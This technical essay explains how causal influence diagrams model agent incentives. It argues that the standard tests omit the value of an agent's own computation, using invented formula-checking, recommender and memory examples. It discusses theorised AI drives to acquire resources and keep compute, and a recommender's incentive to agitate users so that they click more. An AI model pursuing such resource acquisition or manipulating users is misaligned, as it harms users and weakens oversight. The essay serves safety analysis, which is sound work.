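# Why causal influence diagrams leave out an agent's own thinking, and what happens when it is added

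## What a causal influence diagram shows and what the incentive tests ask

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. One node represents the agent's decision, another represents the objective that scores the result, and the rest represent other relevant variables, such as a user's opinions or a student's grades. Arrows run from causes to effects, and into the decision from whatever the agent can observe. Influence diagrams were first used in decision analysis to help people make hard choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used them to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems trained to optimise an objective. Much of that prediction needs only the graph, without any numbers or knowledge of the system's internals. An analyst can follow the arrows from the decision to a variable and on to the objective to tell whether the agent might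 have a reason to influence that variable. More recently, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses CIDs to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

When an analyst draws the plain diagram of an agent whose success depends on hard thinking, the standard tests find no incentive to obtain compute or to think better. This follows from the published definitions, although the papers that give them do not draw the conclusion. Other work gives reasons to expect both incentives. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives" to improve themselves and acquire resources, meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess robot, which plays better from then on if it makes its algorithms more efficient.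 More space, time, free energy and matter also help with almost any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, including better thinking. He argued that even an agent that cares only about one small region of space has reason to gather resources from outside it and build computers that work out better uses for what is inside. But he added that thinking takes time and storage, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, listed self-improvement and resource acquisition as common instrumental goals, and the 2021 paper cites Omohundro and Bostrom where it defines an incentive to control something as a means to utility.

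### The diagram and the model behind it

A CID is a directed acyclic graph $\mathcal{G}$, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows such that following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. The nodes are of three types: decision nodes $D$, utility nodes $U$, and structure nodes $X$ for everything else (some authors call these chance nodes). Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. An arrow into a structure or utility node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is called an "information link" and means that the agent knows the value at the arrow's tail when it decides. The nodes these links come from are the decision's observations, written $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ because they are the parents of $D$.

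In an introductory post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who decides each morning whether to water his lawn. He wants green grass, and before deciding he sees the weather forecast and whether the newspaper came. The weather influences the forecast, and both the weather and the sprinkler influence how green the grass is, so the diagram has an arrow for each of these influences. It also has information links from the forecast and the newspaper to the sprinkler decision.

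Nothing in this picture fixes how much the grass needs water or how good the forecast is. A structural causal influence model (SCIM) adds that. It is a tuple

$$\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, \mathbf{F}, P \rangle$$

in which $\mathcal{G}$ is the CID, $\mathcal{E}$ contains one random input per node (standing for everything the diagram leaves out), $P$ gives those inputs independent probability distributions, and $\mathbf{F}$ contains a function for each node that computes its value from its parents and its random input. Every variable takes finitely many values, and utilities are real numbers.

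The decision node is the exception. It has no function until someone chooses one, and that function is the policy:

$$\pi : \mathrm{dom}(\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{\mathcal{E}^D\}) \to \mathrm{dom}(D)$$

In words, a policy takes what the agent observes, plus a random input that allows it to randomise, and returns an action. Once a policy is in place the SCIM becomes an ordinary causal model, and one can compute the expected utility $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of all the utility nodes. An optimal policy $\pi^*$ is any policy that attains the maximum:

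$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}] = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}]$$

The maximum runs over every function of the right type, however hard it is to find or carry out. For Mr Jones, the set of functions is small. If the forecast is either sun or rain and the newspaper either came or did not, he faces four possible mornings with two actions on each, which gives sixteen policies, not counting those that choose at random.

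The arrows must follow the real mechanism, which a good statistical fit does not guarantee. Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams that yield identical probabilities under every policy, but only one has an arrow from a variable $X$ to utility. If $X$ really affects utility, only that diagram correctly shows whether the agent has an incentive to control $X$. Their theorems cover only diagrams with a single decision, which they consider adequate for supervised learning and for sequential tasks in which one treats the choice of a whole policy as the decision.

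### Which observations an optimal agent can ignore

Mr Jones sees the newspaper, but it is no use to him. We can establish this from the graph alone using a criterion called d-separation, which determines whether information can pass between two nodes for someone who already knows the values of a set $\mathbf{Z}$ of other nodes.

A set of nodes $\mathbf{Z}$ d-separates two nodes if it blocks every path between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A path through a chain $X \to W \to Y$ or a fork $X \leftarrow W \to Y$ is blocked if $W$ is in $\mathbf{Z}$. A path through a collider $X \to W \leftarrow Y$ is blocked unless $W$ or one of its descendants is in $\mathbf{Z}$. For example, rain and a sprinkler may be unrelated, but someone who knows that the grass is wet and then learns that the sprinkler was off has learned something about whether it rained. If $\mathbf{Z}$ d-separates two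 nodes, then under any model on that graph, once $\mathbf{Z}$ is known, learning the value of one node gives no further information about the other.

Given his action and the newspaper, the forecast can still tell Mr Jones something about the grass. The path from forecast back to weather and forward to grass is a fork at weather, and it is open because he does not know the weather. The newspaper tells him nothing more about the grass once his action and the forecast are given, because both paths between them are blocked. The direct path is a chain from newspaper to sprinkler to grass, and the test blocks it by holding the sprinkler setting fixed. The other path runs from newspaper to sprinkler, back to the forecast and the weather, and then to the grass. The sprinkler is a collider on this path, so holding it fixed opens the path at that point, but the path is blocked at the forecast, which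 Mr Jones knows.

An observation of this sort is nonrequisite. In symbols, let $\mathbf{U}^D$ be the utility nodes downstream of the decision, and let $\mathbf{K}$ contain the decision and every observation except $X$. Then $X$ is nonrequisite if

$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid \mathbf{K}$$

that is, if the decision and the other observations together d-separate $X$ from utility. Deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the diagram, $\mathcal{G}^{\min}$.

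The deletion needs a justification because a good policy might happen to depend on the newspaper. Everitt and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. Such a policy can be built from any optimal policy by always giving it the same value for the nonrequisite observation (a value that can actually occur), whatever the true value is. For example, Mr Jones could act every day as though the paper had come. His expected utility would not change, because the newspaper carries no information about the grass.

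### Value of information and value of control

Value of information asks whether the agent would do better if it could see a variable before deciding. Write $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$ for the best expected utility attainable in a model. A variable $X$ has value of information if

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}) < \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \to D})$$

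where the right-hand model includes an information link from $X$ to the decision and the left-hand model lacks it. The definition applies only to variables that are not downstream of the decision, because a link from a consequence back to its cause would create a loop. Bostrom gives essentially the same definition in a footnote and draws two consequences from it. Value of information is never negative, and information that will never affect any decision has zero value. He also warns that the formula assumes that the agent does not value knowledge for its own sake and that other agents cannot see into it.

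The graphical test adds a link from $X$ to the decision, giving the graph $\mathcal{G}_{X \to D}$, and checks whether $X$ is requisite there. The CID admits value of information for $X$ if and only if it is. For Mr Jones, the forecast passes the test, and so does the weather itself, which he would like to see but cannot. The "only if" half follows from d-separation. The "if" half is harder to prove, because an open path shows only that utility can depend statistically on $X$, not that knowing $X$ can ever raise the best attainable utility. Everitt and colleagues prove it by constructing, for each graph that passes the test, a model in which knowing $X$ does raise it.

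Value of control asks instead whether the agent would gain from setting how a variable behaves:

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}) < \max_{g^X} \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{g^X})$$

On the left the agent chooses only its policy. On the right it also chooses $g^X$, a new function for $X$ that takes the same inputs as the old one, and $\mathcal{M}_{g^X}$ is the model after the swap. Controlling $X$ therefore means changing how it responds to its causes, which includes holding it at a constant value. The CID admits positive value of control for $X$ exactly when the minimal reduction $\mathcal{G}^{\min}$ contains a directed path $X \dashrightarrow U$ from $X$ to a utility node. Mr Jones would gain from controlling the weather. He might also gain from controlling the forecast, by making it more accurate, and that path runs through his own decision. The newspaper fails the test because its only directed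 path to the grass uses an information link that the minimal reduction deletes.

Value of control is a poor guide to behaviour because it includes things the agent can't influence, such as the weather in Mr Jones's case. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that, on this measure, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if no move could bring that about.

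### The instrumental control incentive

The instrumental control incentive (ICI) narrows the question to variables the decision can affect. Its definition uses a nested counterfactual, $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$. This is the utility that results when the agent follows its policy and everything downstream responds to the action it takes, except that $X$ behaves as though the agent had taken action $d$. Everitt and colleagues, in the post about Mr Jones, describe this as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through $X$ and one that acts in every other way. The agent has an ICI on $X$ if the copy that acts through $X$ makes a difference to utility.

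In the 2021 definition, a model has an ICI on $X$ in a decision context $\mathbf{pa}^D$ (a particular set of observed values) if this switch changes expected utility whichever optimal policy $\pi^*$ the agent follows. Written as a difference, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq 0$$

The formula does not specify which $d$ it means. Carey and colleagues, who call the same idea a control incentive, are explicit: for every optimal policy there must be some context with positive probability and some alternative decision $d$ for which the difference is not zero. Their version lets the context vary from one optimal policy to another, while the later one fixes it first. The graphical test comes out the same on both. A CID admits an ICI on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path

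$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. The minimal reduction plays no part in this test, and it could make no difference if it did: the reduction deletes only arrows into the decision, and in a graph without loops no path that starts at the decision can use one of those.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the test with a content recommender that chooses which posts to show a user, using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect the user's clicks, which are the system's utility, both directly and by changing the user's later opinions. Every node other than the decision has a directed path to clicks, so the graph admits value of control for all of them, including the user's original opinions, which no post can alter. The ICI test identifies only the clicks and the later opinions, because only these lie on a directed path from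 posts to clicks. The later opinions are the worrying case because a more emotional user may be easier to predict, and a recommender could then raise its click rate with posts that stir up strong emotions.

They propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The diagram then has no path from the influenced opinions to utility, so the ICI on those opinions disappears. The system still has an ICI on predicted clicks, which gives it reason to pick posts the user would like. This depends on the predictions leaving out the effect of earlier posts, which designers might achieve by training the model on posts offered one at a time. Carey and colleagues also caution more generally that the absence of an incentive on one variable is worth little in practice if an incentive on a proxy for it produces the same decisions.

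### Admitting an incentive and having one

All three graphical theorems are about which incentives a graph admits. A graph admits an incentive if at least one choice of functions and probabilities on it produces that incentive. A model has the incentive if its own functions and probabilities produce it, so the fact that a graph admits an incentive does not mean that a particular model on that graph has it.

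A simplified version of the recommender, with invented numbers, shows why. It can show a political post, which leaves the user agitated, or an apolitical post, which leaves the user calm. An agitated user clicks on the political post with probability 0.8, and a calm user would click on it with probability 0.5. Any user clicks on the apolitical post with probability 0.6. The optimal policy is to show the political post, for an expected utility of 0.8. If only the user's opinion responds as though the post had been apolitical, a calm user sees the political post and expected utility drops to 0.5. The difference in the formula is 0.3, so this model has an ICI on the user's opinion.

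If calm users also click on the political post with probability 0.8, and nothing else changes, the optimal policy is still to show it. But the nested counterfactual now also gives 0.8, so the ICI disappears. The diagram stays the same because an arrow allows for an influence but does not guarantee one.

The proofs need only one suitable model per graph, and that model can be extremely artificial. To show that a path $D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$ is enough for an incentive, Carey and colleagues let every variable on the path copy the one before it and set everything else to zero. Utility then equals the decision, the only optimal action is 1, and sending a 0 through $X$ instead lowers utility from 1 to 0. This proves that the graph admits the incentive, but it provides no evidence about any particular recommender.

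If there is no path, then no model on that graph has an ICI, whatever its numbers. A path shows only that some model on the graph has one. The system in question may not, so the analyst still has to check. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the graph does not help compare the strength of different incentives.

### An agent that checks formulas

The content recommender is a poor example for studying an agent's thinking, because much of its difficulty comes from facts about the user that it cannot observe. A better example is an agent that observes everything it needs but still has to work out the answer. The one below is invented and deliberately simple.

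The agent reads a logical formula and says whether it can be satisfied, meaning whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes the whole formula true. "($p$ or $q$) and not $p$" can be satisfied, with $p$ false and $q$ true. "$p$ and not $p$" cannot. The agent earns 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its plain diagram has three nodes and three arrows:

```
Formula (F) ────────────────┐
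     │                      │
     ▼                      ▼
 Answer (A) ───────────► Reward (R)
```

The formula is a structure node, the answer is the decision node, and the reward is the utility node. The arrow from the formula to the answer is an information link, since the agent reads the formula before it answers. The arrows into the reward are causal, because the reward depends on both the formula and the answer.

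To turn the diagram into a SCIM, let $P$ draw the formula from some finite list, let $s(F)$ be 1 if the formula can be satisfied and 0 if not, let the answer be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and set

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A = s(F) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A deterministic policy is a table with a yes or no for each formula. With $N$ formulas on the list, there are $2^N$ such tables.

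The agent uses a computer to produce these answers. It is right with probability 0.6 on a small compute budget and 0.9 on a large one, so the larger budget raises its expected reward by 0.3. The diagram has no node for the budget, and neither probability appears in the diagram or in the functions just given.

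## Running the standard analysis and finding where thinking drops out

The analyst can apply the tests to the formula-checking agent's compute only after adding a node for it, $C$, with the values small and large. Compute then drops out of the analysis at three points: where the agent maximises over policies, where the minimal reduction deletes information links, and where the graph must have no loops. The results about the formula agent are derived from published theorems but have not themselves been published.

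### The maximum is free

Start with $C$ as a node with no arrows at all. The policy that answers $s(F)$ for every formula is one of the $2^N$ possible tables, so the maximum over policies includes it, and the best attainable reward is 1. If the agent could also set $C$, the best attainable reward would still be 1. The value of control over compute is therefore

$$\max_{g^C} \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{g^C}) - \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}) = 1 - 1 = 0,$$

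while the real system gains 0.3 from the larger budget.

The gap arises because a policy in this framework is a function, which only pairs inputs with outputs and has no running time. Filling in the correct table would require checking every formula on the list. The simplest method tries every assignment of true and false, which can take more than a billion attempts for a formula with 30 variables. The analysis maximizes over finished tables, and the model has no term for the work of finding the best one.

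Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) first set out graphical tests of this kind in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, where they state that the agent makes its decisions "exogenously to the model", that is, from outside it. The later SCIM definition keeps that arrangement. It also contains no constraints on what an agent may decide, as Benthall and Lujan (2026) point out in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*. They add some, partly so that models can include limits on cognitive resources. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes such limits using Herbert Simon's term "bounded rationality", meaning that an agent generally cannot compute an optimal policy over all possible futures and has to settle for a course of action that looks adequate given its understanding and resources.

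Compute would be worth 0 here even if the agent could not get the top score. Suppose the grader makes a mistake on one answer in ten, at random. The best attainable reward falls to 0.9, and control over the grader becomes worth 0.1, because the agent would gain by removing the mistakes. Compute is still worth 0, because the best table is the same as before and the agent can have it on either budget.

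Representing the agent's ignorance in the diagram does not help either. In an appendix to the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues note that an agent able to choose an optimal policy must know how the variables depend on each other. They relax this requirement by adding an unobserved node $\Theta$ for whatever the agent does not know, such as how its actions change the state of its environment. The agent starts with a prior over $\Theta$ and updates it on what it sees, but it does the updating and the planning that follows perfectly, without using any time or computation. $\Theta$ stands for missing information about the environment, so it cannot represent what the formula agent lacks, which is a conclusion it has yet to work out from information it already has.

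### An arrow from compute to the answer

The obvious repair is to connect the budget to the answer:

```
Compute (C)        Formula (F) ────┐
     │                  │          │
     ▼                  │          ▼
 Answer (A) ◄───────────┘      Reward (R)
     │                             ▲
     └─────────────────────────────┘
```

The arrow is an information link, so it lets the agent know its budget when it answers. It can't represent the budget improving the agent's answers, because there is no function at $A$ for the budget to enter. Everitt and colleagues observed in 2021 that, for this reason, an analyst can add a link into a decision without adapting any of the model's functions. The new link does enlarge the set of policies. The agent can now give different answers to the same formula on different budgets, so there are $2^{2N}$ deterministic policies instead of $2^N$, though none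 of them scores more than 1.

The graphical test then removes the link. To see whether $C$ is requisite, hold fixed the answer and the other observation, which is the formula, and look for an open path from $C$ to the reward. There are two candidates:

- $C \to A \to R$ is a chain through the answer, and holding the answer fixed blocks it.
- $C \to A \leftarrow F \to R$ has a collider at the answer, so holding the answer fixed opens it there. But the path then runs through the formula, which is a fork that the agent observes, and that blocks it.

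So $C \perp R \mid \{A, F\}$, which makes the observation nonrequisite, and the minimal reduction deletes the arrow, leaving no directed path from $C$ to the reward. By the theorem on value of control, no model on this graph gives compute a positive value, whatever its functions and probabilities. This result is stronger than the previous calculation, which found a value of zero for one particular reward.

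### Any thought derived from the observations is nonrequisite

Thinking also drops out if the analyst adds the product of the thinking instead of the budget, such as a page of working or a solver program's verdict, and lets the agent see it. This happens for every decision problem of this type.

Let $D$ be a decision with observations $\mathbf{O}$. Add a node $T$ for a thought, whose parents all belong to $\mathbf{O}$ and whose only child is $D$. The thought may also use a random input of its own. The claim is that

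$$T \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid \{D\} \cup \mathbf{O},$$

so that $T$ is nonrequisite on any such graph.

To prove it, take any path from $T$ to a utility node. If the path begins with an arrow into $T$, the next node is a parent of $T$, which the agent observes. The path uses an arrow out of this node, so the node is not a collider, and observing it blocks the path. If the path instead begins with an arrow out of $T$, the next node is $D$. If the path then follows an arrow out of $D$, $D$ is the middle of a chain, and holding $D$ fixed blocks the path. If it instead goes backwards along an arrow into $D$, the collider at $D$ is open, but the next node is another of the agent's observations. Because this node has an arrow into $D$, it is not a collider on the path, and it cannot be the final utility node, since utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. Observing it therefore blocks the path, so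 every path from $T$ to a utility node is blocked.

The argument also covers reasoning with many nodes, provided that the thoughts take inputs only from the observations and each other, and lead only to each other and the decision. Any path out of this network must go through an observation or $D$, and is blocked for the same reasons as before.

There is a second way to see the result that uses no graphs. Let $\tau$ be the procedure that turns observations into a thought, and let $\pi(\mathbf{o}, t)$ be any policy that makes use of the thought. Define a new policy

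$$\pi'(\mathbf{o}) = \pi(\mathbf{o}, \tau(\mathbf{o})).$$

The policy $\pi'$ always chooses the same action as $\pi$ but uses only the observations. Since every function counts as a policy, $\pi'$ was already available to the agent. The thinking now happens inside the policy, and the diagram doesn't represent the computation it takes. If $\tau$ uses randomness, the agent can do at least as well by picking, for each set of observations, the value of the thought that leads to the best action.

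Both conditions on $T$ matter. A "thought" that draws on something the agent does not otherwise observe, such as a database search, adds new information and can be requisite. If thinking affects utility other than through the decision, for example through the electricity bill, there can be an incentive on it, but only because of the bill.

The 2019 paper gives an example of the general result. A machine learning system recommends how many calories a user should eat to become as fit as possible. The right amount depends on the user's physical activity, which the system can't observe. It sees a step count from a fitness tracker and a noisy estimate of walking distance, which the tracker calculates from the step count alone. Everitt and colleagues show that the step count is useful to the system and the distance estimate is not. They cite the data processing inequality, the theorem in information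 theory that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. The same pattern holds for control, since new firmware that made the step count more accurate would allow better recommendations, but a better estimate of walking distance would have "no value at all".

This is correct for an optimal recommender, but it need not be for a real one. A small trained model that is bad at turning steps into distance could well recommend better if something else had already done the conversion. The inequality uses a measure of information that ignores the effort of extracting it. If half of the formulas on the list can be satisfied, the right answer has one bit of uncertainty before the agent reads the formula and none afterwards, even if the fastest computer would need a century to find it.

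Everitt and colleagues also sort the reasons for wanting control over a variable into two kinds. Control can change utility directly, as more exercise would by improving fitness, or it can make an observation more informative, as the firmware would. They say, correctly for their framework, that these two kinds cover every case in which control has value. Better thinking belongs to neither kind, because it improves what the agent does with its information without changing that information.

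Skill can have value in this framework when it belongs to a variable in the diagram. In a variant of the fitness example, the tracker's designer is an ordinary node upstream of a useful observation, and control over the designer's ability has value because a better designer might have built a better tracker. The recommender's own ability has no node; it is part of the policy, which the analysis has already set to its best possible value.

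### Renting compute before answering

An instrumental control incentive (ICI) on compute requires a path $A \dashrightarrow C \dashrightarrow R$. But the diagram has an arrow from compute to the answer, so a path from the answer back to compute would create a loop, which the definition of a diagram forbids. The formula agent therefore cannot have an ICI on the compute used to produce its own answer, for any numerical values in the model.

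This is reasonable as far as it goes, since an answer cannot pay for the computation that produced it. An agent can still act beforehand. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* describes an agent as continuously deciding how much computation, money and human attention to spend on choosing its next action, alongside the choice itself. To model this, split the decision in two. At $D_1$ the agent decides whether to rent a larger computer, and at $D_2$ it answers:

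```
Rent (D1) ───► Compute (C) ───► Answer (D2) ───► Reward (R)
                                     ▲               ▲
                                     │               │
                                Formula (F) ─────────┘
```

The diagram now has no loop, and a directed path runs from the decision to rent, through compute, to the reward, so the incentive seems to have come back.

It has not, as long as the agent answers optimally at $D_2$. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the test for value of information to diagrams with several decisions. It leaves value of control and ICIs in such diagrams to future work, so the argument for compute has to rely on value of information.

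Their results apply to diagrams that are soluble, meaning that one can choose the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules the agent followed at earlier ones. We can check this by adding a node $\Pi_1$ that points to $D_1$ and stands for the rule the agent uses there. The diagram is soluble if $D_2$ and its observations d-separate $\Pi_1$ from the reward. They do, because every path from $\Pi_1$ runs through $C$ as the middle of a chain, and the agent observes $C$ at $D_2$. The analyst can therefore first find the best rule for answering, then the best rule for renting.

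The next step is to delete nonrequisite information links one at a time until none remain. The link from compute to the answer is deleted immediately, because the formula and the answer block the same two paths as in the diagram with one decision. Van Merwijk and colleagues restate Nilsson and Lauritzen's 2000 theorem that any link deleted by this procedure has zero value of information in every model on the graph. After the deletion, no path leads from $D_1$ to the reward.

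Deleting one link can also make another nonrequisite. Suppose the agent sees the length of the formula before it decides whether to rent. A sensible agent would want this information, since long formulas tend to be harder. At first the length is requisite at $D_1$, because it carries information about the formula and the formula affects the reward. Once the link from compute to the answer is deleted, $D_1$ has no utility node downstream of it, so the length becomes nonrequisite too. The reduced diagram then leaves out both the benefit of thinking and any reason to estimate how much thinking the problem needs.

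An agent that answers optimally at $D_2$ gives $s(F)$ and earns 1 whether or not it rented, so renting gains it nothing. If renting costs 0.1, the optimal agent earns 1 without the rental and 0.9 with it, so the model recommends never renting. This is bad advice for the real agent, which earns 0.6 without the rental and $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ with it. A modeller who adds the price of compute to a standard diagram and changes nothing else therefore gets an agent that avoids compute. Benthall and Lujan describe resource-rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science in which the agent weighs expected results against the resources that thinking uses. This only works if results get worse when the agent thinks less, and in the standard diagram they never do, because the agent is assumed to find the best answer however little it thinks.

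In diagrams with one decision, the minimal reduction makes no difference to the ICI test. With two decisions it can, because the path from $D_1$ uses the information link from compute into $D_2$. An analyst who follows the arrows without first deleting nonrequisite links will report an ICI on compute. The definition, applied to $D_1$, does not support this, because it requires a difference to utility under every optimal policy, and every model on this graph has an optimal policy whose answers ignore compute. The real system does have this incentive, but the model does not imply it. It could if $D_2$ followed a fixed, fallible rule that depended on compute.

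### Is perfect rationality a harmless limit?

These results assume perfect rationality. Everitt and colleagues list this among the limitations of their 2019 paper, where they say the assumption is implicit throughout and "almost always unrealistic". They defend it by arguing that rational behaviour is the limit that increasing intelligence approaches, so describing it gives an important clue to what an agent strives towards. The list of limitations in the 2021 paper omits rationality, but the assumption is still common. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), which is about when a group counts as a single agent, mainly uses "best response" rationality, on which an agent does whatever is best for it given everything else. It leaves a detailed study of the alternatives to future work, but shows that the choice can matter, because some groups count as agents under other concepts of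 rationality and not under this one.

The defence is plausible for most variables. If ever better recommenders come closer and closer to the optimal one, then what the optimal one has reason to influence is a fair guide to where they are heading. Whether this works for compute depends on how the incentive behaves on the way to the limit, and a simple curve can test that. Let the formula agent's accuracy with $c$ units of compute be

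$$a(c) = 1 - 0.5 \cdot 2^{-c}.$$

With no compute it guesses and is right half the time, and each further unit halves its error rate. The small and large budgets fit on this curve exactly two units apart, since going from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the error from 0.4 to 0.1. One more unit is worth

$$a(c+1) - a(c) = 0.5 \cdot 2^{-c} - 0.5 \cdot 2^{-(c+1)} = 2^{-(c+2)}.$$

This is positive at every finite $c$ and reaches zero only in the limit. An incentive test gives a yes or a no, so for this agent the correct answer to "would more compute help?" is yes at every finite amount of compute and no at the limit. The answer at the limit is therefore a bad guide to the answer for any agent with finite compute.

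A defender can fairly reply that the size of the incentive matters more than whether one exists, and that the size shrinks toward zero as the agent gets more compute. If compute costs 0.01 a unit, the agent buys a fifth unit, which adds about 0.016 to its accuracy, but not a sixth, which would add only about 0.008. After the fifth unit, "no reason to buy more" is the right description. The accuracy curve is also invented. A solver that tries every assignment finishes after finitely many steps, and more compute is then worth exactly nothing to it.

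But the value of one more unit is only one of the quantities that matter. Another is how much the agent would lose with no compute at all:

| Compute | Accuracy | Gain from one more unit | Loss from having none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 unit | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 2 units | 0.875 | 0.0625 | 0.375 |
| 5 units | 0.984 | 0.0078 | 0.484 |
| 10 units | 0.9995 | 0.0002 | 0.4995 |
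| Limit of the curve | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Optimal agent in the diagram | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same accuracy but differ in how much compute is worth. As the real agent improves, the loss from having no compute rises towards 0.5. For the optimal agent in the diagram, the loss is 0, because that agent answers perfectly on any budget. So the defence fails here on the size of the incentive as well as on whether there is one. This loss is also closer to what the ICI measures, because the definition compares the agent's actual decision with an alternative, and one alternative at $D_1$ is to rent nothing. A very capable agent of this kind has little reason to acquire more compute but a strong reason to keep what it has. A better algorithm would not change that, since without compute the agent still has to guess. The solver that finishes has the same reason to keep its computer.

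Everitt and colleagues warn in the same list that graphical tests overestimate incentives. With compute, the tests make the opposite error and rule out an incentive that the real system has.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt that assumes limited regret instead of exact optimality. Regret is the gap between what an agent's policy achieves and the best achievable. The agent faces many small changes to its environment, some of which hide its observations, and keeps its regret to at most $\delta$ each time. For almost all diagrams that meet certain conditions, its behaviour then determines an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. The bound on the model's error shrinks to zero at $\delta = 0$. The formula agent has a regret of 0.4 on the small budget and 0.1 on the large one, so a theorem of this form could apply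 to it. But the theorem is about what an agent's behaviour reveals, whereas the incentive tests are about what the agent has reason to control. The theorem also takes $\delta$ as given, and nothing in the diagram represents what the agent could do to reduce it.

The assumption is useful because it keeps the tests independent of how the agent is built. Van Merwijk and colleagues consider it an advantage that influence diagrams abstract from much of the internal complexity of modern AI systems. To find out whether a content recommender has an incentive to change its users' opinions, an analyst needs to know the objective and the causal structure, but not whether the recommender is a simple statistical model or a large neural network. If the analysis included accuracy curves, the same recommender built in two ways could need two analyses, and designers seldom know such curves in advance.

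Some of the theory doesn't depend on the assumption. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under any policy, good or bad, there is no ICI without a directed path from the decision through the variable to utility. If an agent's action can't affect utility through a variable, the agent can't gain by influencing that variable, however poor its policy. Their proof about value of control does depend on the assumption, because it replaces the agent's policy with an equally good one that ignores nonrequisite observations. Such a replacement is certain to exist only if the agent can use any policy. An agent that answers well only when it has seen the solver's output has no such replacement, so the analyst isn't justified in deleting the link for that agent.

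## Sorting the resource: compute, memory or deliberation time

An agent that works on a hard problem uses a processor, memory and time. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) treats such resources as versions of one quantity, the "complexity" of the algorithm the agent chooses, which can stand for running time, storage space, the number of states in the program, or how hard the program is to think of. An analyst who uses causal influence diagrams has to decide first which resource is at issue, because the standard diagram can represent lost information and a penalty for delay, but not an agent that has the information and has yet to work out what follows from it. The numerical examples about bits, formulas and laboratory results are invented, and the results derived from them are unpublished, as are those about compute.

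### Memory of what the agent saw earlier

Traditional influence diagrams assume "no forgetting", meaning that at each decision the agent still knows everything it knew at earlier ones. Nilsson and Lauritzen (2000), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, show this assumption by drawing arrows into each decision from every earlier decision and from everything the agent knew when making it. Some authors leave these arrows out and expect the reader to infer them.

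Lauritzen and Nilsson dropped the no-forgetting assumption in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (2001). In their limited-memory influence diagram (LIMID), the parents of a decision are exactly the variables that the agent knows and takes into account when it decides. A missing arrow means that the agent has forgotten the variable or never knew it. Everitt and colleagues (2021) read their diagrams the same way, so a CID can represent forgetting if the analyst has not added the no-forgetting arrows.

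Lauritzen and Nilsson's example is a pig breeder who keeps a pig for four months and then sells it, for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it is diseased. In each of the first three months, the breeder gives the pig an imperfect test for the disease and can then pay 100 kroner for an injection. A breeder with full records can earn 729 kroner on average. One who sees only the current month's test can earn 727, by not injecting in the first month and injecting after a positive test in the second or third, so the records are worth 2 kroner. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) call this kind of gain the "value of recall" and show that in general it has no upper limit.

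Forgetting also greatly reduces the number of possible strategies. The breeder without records has 64 deterministic strategies. With records, each decision can depend on everything that came before it, and the number rises to $2^{42}$, over four trillion. *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (2013) presents this as a trade-off between the quality of a strategy and the difficulty of finding it. The diagram shows only the quality, since 727 and 729 are both earnings for a breeder who has already found the best strategy. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) argues correctly that influence diagrams must allow imperfect recall if they are to handle bounded rationality. But allowing it isn't enough, because the breeder without records still calculates perfectly.

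### A bit that the agent must report later

Suppose an agent sees a random bit in the morning and has to report it in the evening, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In between, the bit sits in a memory store, which keeps it with probability 0.8 and replaces it with a random bit with probability 0.2.

```
Bit (B) ───► Store (S) ───► Report (D) ───► Reward (R)
   │                                            ▲
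   └────────────────────────────────────────────┘
```

If the agent also made some decision in the morning while observing the bit, the no-forgetting assumption adds an arrow from the bit to the report. The agent can report the bit directly and score 1, whatever the store holds. The store is nonrequisite for the same reason as any thought derived from the observations, so the minimal reduction deletes its link, and improving the store has a value of 0.

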